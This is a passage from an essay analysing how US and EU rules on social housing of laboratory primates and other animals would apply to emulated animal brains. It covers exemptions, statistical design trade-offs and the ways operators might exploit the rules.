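The requirement to judge compatibility from "actual observations" would carry over well to emulated animals, because a simulation can record everything two animals do, while staff in a real monkey room see a pair for a few minutes at a time.

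The requirement that a singly housed primate see and hear others would be much harder to meet for an emulated animal, because somebody would have to program every sight and sound. The Code of Federal Regulations lists mirrors as enrichment, in a separate paragraph from social grouping, so an operator could not count a macaque's reflection as its companion.

The paragraph on restraint devices provides for a daily hour of free movement. An emulated brain that runs without a body cannot move at all. The rule probably wouldn't cover this case, because a missing body is not a "device", but the reason for the rule would still apply.

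The review dates are based on time passing at the same rate for the animal and the committee, so an emulation running 20 times faster than real time would spend 20 simulated years alone between yearly reviews.

### The European rule, clause by clause

The European Union requires "stable groups of compatible individuals". An emulated group could be more stable than a real one, because no member has to die, fall ill or move to another laboratory. But emulation also allows a new kind of instability. Sandberg told Live Science that an operator can stop an emulation, delete it or restore it from a backup, without its memories since the backup. Suppose the operator restores one macaque of a pair to its state of three months ago, before the two had met. It would not recognize its partner, which would still remember living with it. A sensible version of the rule would require operators to pause and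 restore the members of a group together.

The directive requires some sensory contact for an animal that lives alone, but an emulation could have that contact and be almost unaffected by it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly's simulated eyes feed activity into the brain model, but calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. A second fly in that arena would be visible to the first but make almost no difference to it. For emulations, the rule would have to require signals that reach the brain and can influence the animal.

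The directive also requires a competent person to check every animal at least once a day. This rule would apply to emulated animals without rewording, but a laboratory running 5,000 emulated macaques would need about 83 hours of staff time a day to spend one minute on each. Software could pick out the animals that sat hunched or bit themselves, though the legislature would have to decide whether that counted as a check.

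The directive's section on enrichment requires that "all animals" have a space complex enough for a wide range of normal behaviour, and some control and choice over their surroundings. This includes solitary animals, so an octopus exempt from group housing would still be entitled to both.

### Which grounds for single housing survive

Most of the reasons that laboratories give for keeping monkeys alone depend on having real bodies in a real building.

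| Ground | In a simulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Mostly falls away, since a simulated infection need not spread | Reasoning |
| Wounds | Injuries can be switched off, but fear and defeat remain | Experiments on rodents, extended by reasoning |
| Frailty | Falls away if the body is the cause, but not if the brain is | Reasoning |
| No partner | Falls away, since the operator can copy one | A source on copying; nobody knows how well copies get on |
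| Cost | Survives as the cost of computing | Published estimates per neuron |
| Instruments | Mostly fall away | Reasoning |
| Scientific reasons | Survive intact | The wording of both rules |

A laboratory that wants to keep SIV-infected macaques apart to prevent contagion would lose its main argument if the animals were emulated. If it modelled the infection at all, it could let the virus affect one animal and block transmission to the other, unless it was studying transmission itself. An old macaque with arthritis could have a simulated body with healthy joints, but one whose brain had deteriorated would still be frail, and a vigorous partner might still bully it.

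**Wounds.** A fight can harm an animal without wounding it. *Not just a witness*, a review of stress research, describes experiments in which a mouse or rat behind a clear, perforated divider watches another animal lose a fight. The witness can see, hear and smell the fight, but neither fighter touches it. After repeated sessions, witnesses of both sexes gained less weight, had disturbed stress hormones and showed anxious or depressed behavior.

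These were rodents watching real attacks on other animals, but the results still make it unlikely that switching off injuries would make a bad partner harmless. Restoring the loser from a backup would remove its memory of the fight and any lasting fear, but the animal would already have been afraid.

A lack of partners was the most common obstacle to social housing in the 2020 survey by Baker and colleagues. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, as long as there is hardware to run it on. An operator with one emulated macaque could therefore copy it to provide a potential partner.

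Two copies of the same monkey may or may not get on. Female macaques with similar temperaments tend to be friendlier to each other, and two copies would start with identical temperaments. But two copies of a dominant male may both expect to dominate. It would be safer to scan two monkeys that already lived together peacefully, and then always copy them as a pair. This would mean killing a second monkey, but the same two scans could be used for every later pair.

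**Computing requirements.** Zanichelli and colleagues put the simplest common model of a neuron at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. A detailed model that tracks the flow of ions takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. With about 6 billion neurons, a second emulated macaque would add from 24 trillion to more than 6,000 trillion operations per simulated second.

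At the scale of a mammal's brain, memory and the links between processors limit an emulation more than processor speed does. A second macaque would need its own memory, because its connections would change with its own experience. It would put little extra strain on the links, because the sights, sounds and touches that pass between two monkeys involve far less data than the traffic inside each brain. A partner should therefore roughly double the cost without making the engineering much harder. A partner for a fly would be cheap, because one graphics processor can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

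Cost is not a legal ground for housing real monkeys alone. A doubled computing bill is hardly a better reason to house an emulated animal alone than the price of new cages is for a real monkey.

An operator can read the state of a simulated body directly, so nobody needs to tether an emulated animal or collect its urine. But both laws leave "scientific reasons" undefined, so an operator could still cite other scientific reasons to house an emulated animal alone, even if the most common uses of the exemption disappear.

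Researchers might use the exemption from social housing more often for emulated animals than for living ones. An operator can start a lone emulation from the same state as often as needed, and a companion adds a second source of variation to every run. Researchers could come to see experiments on isolated emulations as better controlled, as they once did with singly caged animals.

### Forty macaques, alone or in pairs

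Suppose a laboratory wants to test an anxiety drug on forty emulated macaques, giving the drug to half and a placebo to the rest. It asks to house each one alone, because paired animals influence each other and so give less information than the same number of independent ones.

The statistical point is correct. If each group contains *m* animals and the correlation between the results of animals in the same group is *r*, the loss of information is given by the design effect:

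design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

For pairs with a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.3. Forty paired macaques then give as much information as 40 / 1.3, or about 31, independent ones. To match 40 independent macaques, the laboratory needs 40 × 1.3 = 52 paired ones, 12 more.

A correlation of 0.3 looks high. Luciano and Churchill (2025), in *The impact of co-housing on murine aging studies*, measured how similar the lifespans of cage-mates were among 22,385 mice from six studies. The overall correlation was about 0.05. At that level, the laboratory would need only 42 paired macaques. Cage-mates can be more alike in traits that they directly affect in each other. In one of the six studies, the correlation for frailty was about 0.07, perhaps because mice pull out each other's fur and whiskers. Two macaques that rest and groom together might well be more alike in their behaviour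 than mice are in their lifespans, so 0.3 is not absurd. But the laboratory should have to show where its figure comes from.

The correlation can also be negative. If one partner takes most of the food, a good result for one comes with a bad result for the other. With a correlation of −0.1, the design effect is 0.9, and forty paired macaques provide as much information as 44 single ones.

#### What the extra runs cost

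The 12 extra runs use more computing and, if emulated macaques can suffer, also subject 12 more animals to the harm of the test. Suppose the test does each animal 10 units of harm and living alone adds 4. (These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure either harm.) Forty macaques housed alone then suffer 40 × 14 = 560 units, and 52 housed in pairs suffer 52 × 10 = 520, so pairing is slightly better. If living alone adds only 2 units, the forty suffer 480 and pairing is worse.

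Pairing reduces total harm if living alone does more than *r* times as much harm as the test. With a correlation of 0.3, the threshold is 30 percent of the test's harm, and with the figure from mice, it is only 5 percent. Pairing is therefore better when a mild test would otherwise keep macaques alone for months, but if a painful test lasts an hour, it could be better to separate the animals for that hour.

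Such sums leave out the harm that paired animals can do by bullying each other. Some people would also object to creating 12 more animals for a harmful test, even if the total harm were lower. The runs also have to end, and BioEdge asks whether repeatedly deleting copies of an emulation respects its dignity.

#### Designs that need neither solitude nor 12 more macaques

The figure of 52 assumes that both partners get the same treatment. If the laboratory instead gives the drug to one partner and the placebo to the other, whatever the two have in common cancels out when the researchers compare them. The correlation then reduces the number of animals needed to 40 × (1 − 0.3) = 28, which is 12 fewer than with single housing.

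Some evidence supports mixing animals in this way. Walker, Fureix and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed-strain housing for female C57BL/6, DBA/2, and BALB/c mice*, housed 240 female mice in trios, either all of one strain or one of each of three strains. Mixing did not harm the mice's welfare or change the differences between strains on any of 26 measures, and the results varied less. In simulated experiments, the mixed design usually needed less than half as many mice. But the study compared mixed trios with single-strain trios, not with mice living alone. Strain also cannot spread between cage-mates, whereas a macaque calmed by a drug may calm its partner, which would make the drug look weaker than it is.

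Emulation allows another design that no real laboratory could use. Each of the forty macaques could have an untested partner, and all forty partners could start as copies of the same animal in the same state. This would give every tested macaque the same company while keeping their results independent, since no two would share a partner.

| Design | Macaques run | Harm if living alone costs 4 | Harm if living alone costs 2 |
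|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 40 | 560 | 480 |
| Pairs, same treatment for both | 52 | 520 | 520 |
| Pairs, one drug and one placebo | 28 | 280 | 280 |
| Each with an untested partner | 80 | 400 | 400 |

(The table uses a correlation of 0.3, counts 10 units of harm per tested animal and treats company as harmless. All four designs measure the drug's effect equally precisely, provided that in the third it does not affect the partner.)

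The last design requires twice as much computing. It also lets the untested partners see their companions in distress, which the experiments on witnesses suggest is harmful in itself. The laboratory could limit this harm by separating each pair during the test.

The need for 12 more runs is a poor justification for housing 40 macaques individually. A European authority could refuse the exemption because the experiment works with pairs. An American committee could also refuse, but section 3.81 would let it approve the exemption because the proposal gives a scientific reason.

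#### Copies of one macaque

The laboratory's argument is even weaker if all forty macaques are copies from one scan. Copies with different random starting conditions can show how that one macaque responds on average, and adding 12 more requires only computing, though those copies might suffer. But the copies provide very little information about macaques in general.

*Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* works through the same problem with cells from rats. If a study uses 20 cells from each of ten rats, and cells from the same rat have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 cells provide about as much information as 19 independent cells. By the same formula, forty copies of one macaque with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent macaques. A laboratory that accepts this much dependence between its subjects has no good reason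 to worry about the influence of a cage-mate.

If the 40 emulations came from 40 different monkeys, adding 12 would mean scanning and killing 12 more monkeys. That would be a serious argument against the 52-animal design, but not against the 28- or 80-animal designs, because copies can serve as the untested partners.

### New ways round a rule

#### The crude companion

An operator could avoid the cost of emulating a second brain by writing a simple program that looks like a macaque, sits nearby and occasionally grooms, and then recording it as a compatible conspecific. The American rule refers to "nonhuman primates" and the European one to "individuals", so a script should not qualify. But the operator could reply that the emulated macaque is a program too, and that if the law counts one program as a primate, there must be a reason to reject another.

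Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. Like their model trained on a diary, a scripted companion would probably fail once events went beyond what its author had put in. It might groom convincingly for a week and then do nothing when its partner was frightened or started a game its author had not thought of.

One remedy is to require the companion to be emulated to the same standard as the first animal. This rule is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it doubles the computing needed and creates a second animal that may suffer.

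The other remedy is for the law to accept any companion, however simple, if the macaque's behavior and brain responses over a long period match those it would have with a full partner. A script presumably feels nothing, so the macaque could have company without another animal being made to suffer. However, somebody would first have to run full pairs to learn what a normal response looks like. The test would also have to be long and varied, because the cloth dummies that soothed the isolated monkeys at Wisconsin would have passed a short test of calmness.

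#### The label that no longer fits

Both rules depend on the species, but an operator can change an emulated brain enough to put its species in doubt, by removing its need for company or replacing damaged regions with parts of another species' brain. The operator could then say that the result is not a macaque and does not exist "in nature".

Editing an emulated animal's brain so that it no longer needs company might exempt it from the American rule. The European rule is harder to avoid because it exempts only naturally solitary animals, and an animal made solitary by editing is not naturally solitary.

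An emulation's label can also suggest social needs that the emulation lacks. Eon Systems' model has a real fly's wiring but largely lacks hunger, learning and hormonal changes, so it may not need company even though living flies react to being alone.

The simplest remedy is for an altered emulation to keep the label of the original animal until tests show that its needs have changed. Some animals would then get company that did them no good, and researchers would have to pay for the tests. Operators could also state which senses, drives and forms of learning each model has, which would be more useful to an inspector than the word "fly". Eon Systems is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. Operators' statements would take work to prepare and verify, and an operator who wanted an exemption would have a motive to leave things out.

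#### Approving one's own exemption

A US facility already chooses the committee that grants its scientific exemptions, though the committee must include an outsider. A company, or a hobbyist working at home, might act as researcher, veterinarian and committee at once for an emulation. Scars can show that a monkey has bitten itself, but whoever runs an emulation could remove such evidence by restoring the emulation from an earlier backup.

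Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An emulation is less vulnerable if several independent parties can supply what it needs, or if the party that controls it has less freedom to withhold those things. An emulated macaque can hardly get company from anyone but its operator, so a legal remedy would mainly have to limit the operator's freedom to withhold it.

A legislature could require an outside body to approve each exemption, much as European authorities approve experiments on living animals. This would add fees and delays, and reviewers would be overwhelmed if the rule covered every fly emulated by a hobbyist. The legislature could start with emulated mammals and leave simpler models to a published code of practice.

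Another possibility is to license operators, which Chomanski compares to proposals for licensing parents. He raises the same objection, that interest groups could capture the licensing body, especially if creating emulations brought money or prestige. He also doubts that monitoring would help, since several studies found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. This comparison is loose because family life leaves few records of the kind a simulation can keep, such as an hourly log of whether an animal had a companion.

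A tamper-proof log of that kind, held by somebody other than the operator, would probably be the most useful safeguard. It would record pauses, deletions and restored backups as well as housing. Storage would cost little if the log contained only such events. Confidentiality would be a bigger problem, because records of when animals were run and restarted could reveal a good deal about a company's research.

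### Company as a harm to solitary animals

Requiring a partner for every emulated animal could be cruel to Syrian hamsters, though a legislature might be tempted to do so because partners are so easy to copy. Adult female hamsters attack males for most of their reproductive cycle, and a male in a small simulated cage could not get away. In a real laboratory, staff would see the wounds and separate the two. In a simulation without wounds, staff would have no such obvious sign, and the attacks could continue for months.

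An emulated octopus could be worse off. Large octopuses sometimes eat smaller ones, and an operator who did not want to lose an animal would presumably make it impossible for one to kill the other. The smaller octopus would then have to live with an animal that kept trying to eat it.

These are inferences, and not every solitary animal would suffer from company, since some captive hamsters and one small octopus species tolerate it. But the risk is large enough that a rule should not require company for solitary species by default.

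### An emulated fly with nothing

The opposite mistake is to assume that an animal classed as solitary needs nothing from others. A week alone disturbs the sleep and feeding of living fruit flies, but a legislature that extended the rules to emulated insects could easily list fruit flies as solitary because they do not live in organised groups.

Eon Systems' fly has an arena with invisible taste cues, a food source drawn as slices of banana, and virtual dust that makes it stop and groom. The company's account mentions no other fly. Being alone is unlikely to matter to the present model, which has almost no internal state that isolation could change. A later model that could sleep, learn and go hungry might react to isolation as living flies do, and under a blanket exemption nobody would have to check whether it did.

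Such a fly might not need a full companion. The smell of other flies or an occasional touch might partly make up for the lack of company, as taps on the dish did for roundworms. Eon Systems says its kind of model can represent smells by activating the right receptor neurons, so adding the smell of other flies would be a modest change.

An exemption from group housing should therefore leave the other duties in place, as the European exemption for octopuses does. No such duties exist for flies, so a law for emulations would have to create them.

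### A species list or the individual's behaviour

A legislature could avoid both mistakes by basing each animal's housing on its own behaviour. The operator could put a potential companion behind a door that the animal can open and close, with a den on each side so that either can retreat. If the animal kept the door open and rested near the other, it would get company. If it stayed in its den or became agitated, it would live alone, with enrichment. This would also satisfy the European requirement to give animals some control and choice.

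Emulation largely removes the main danger of such a trial, a fatal first meeting. The operator can save both animals' states beforehand, stop the trial at the first attack and restore the animals to those states.

Emulation also allows a better comparison than any study of real monkeys. Researchers could start two identical copies of an animal, give only one a companion, and compare them a month later. Because one copy would probably have a worse month than it needed to, researchers should run this test a few times for each kind of animal rather than for every individual.

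Behaviour can also mislead. Hamsters came to prefer places where they had fought, which does not show that fighting was good for them. A rule should therefore require assessing signs of stress as well as choices. The operator of an emulation could also examine its brain activity, though nobody knows exactly which activity amounts to distress.

A species list is much easier to apply, but it misses differences of sex and season and fails for any brain that an operator has altered. Testing each animal with a companion deals with all of these, though it takes some computing and some introductions will fail. The list could still determine how to start each test, for instance with the companion at a distance for an octopus and close by for a macaque.

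An operator can repeat the trial until it produces the result they want. If a macaque stays away from its companion in one run out of twenty, the operator could submit that run and ask for an exemption. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the number of trials in advance and require the operator to keep records of them all.
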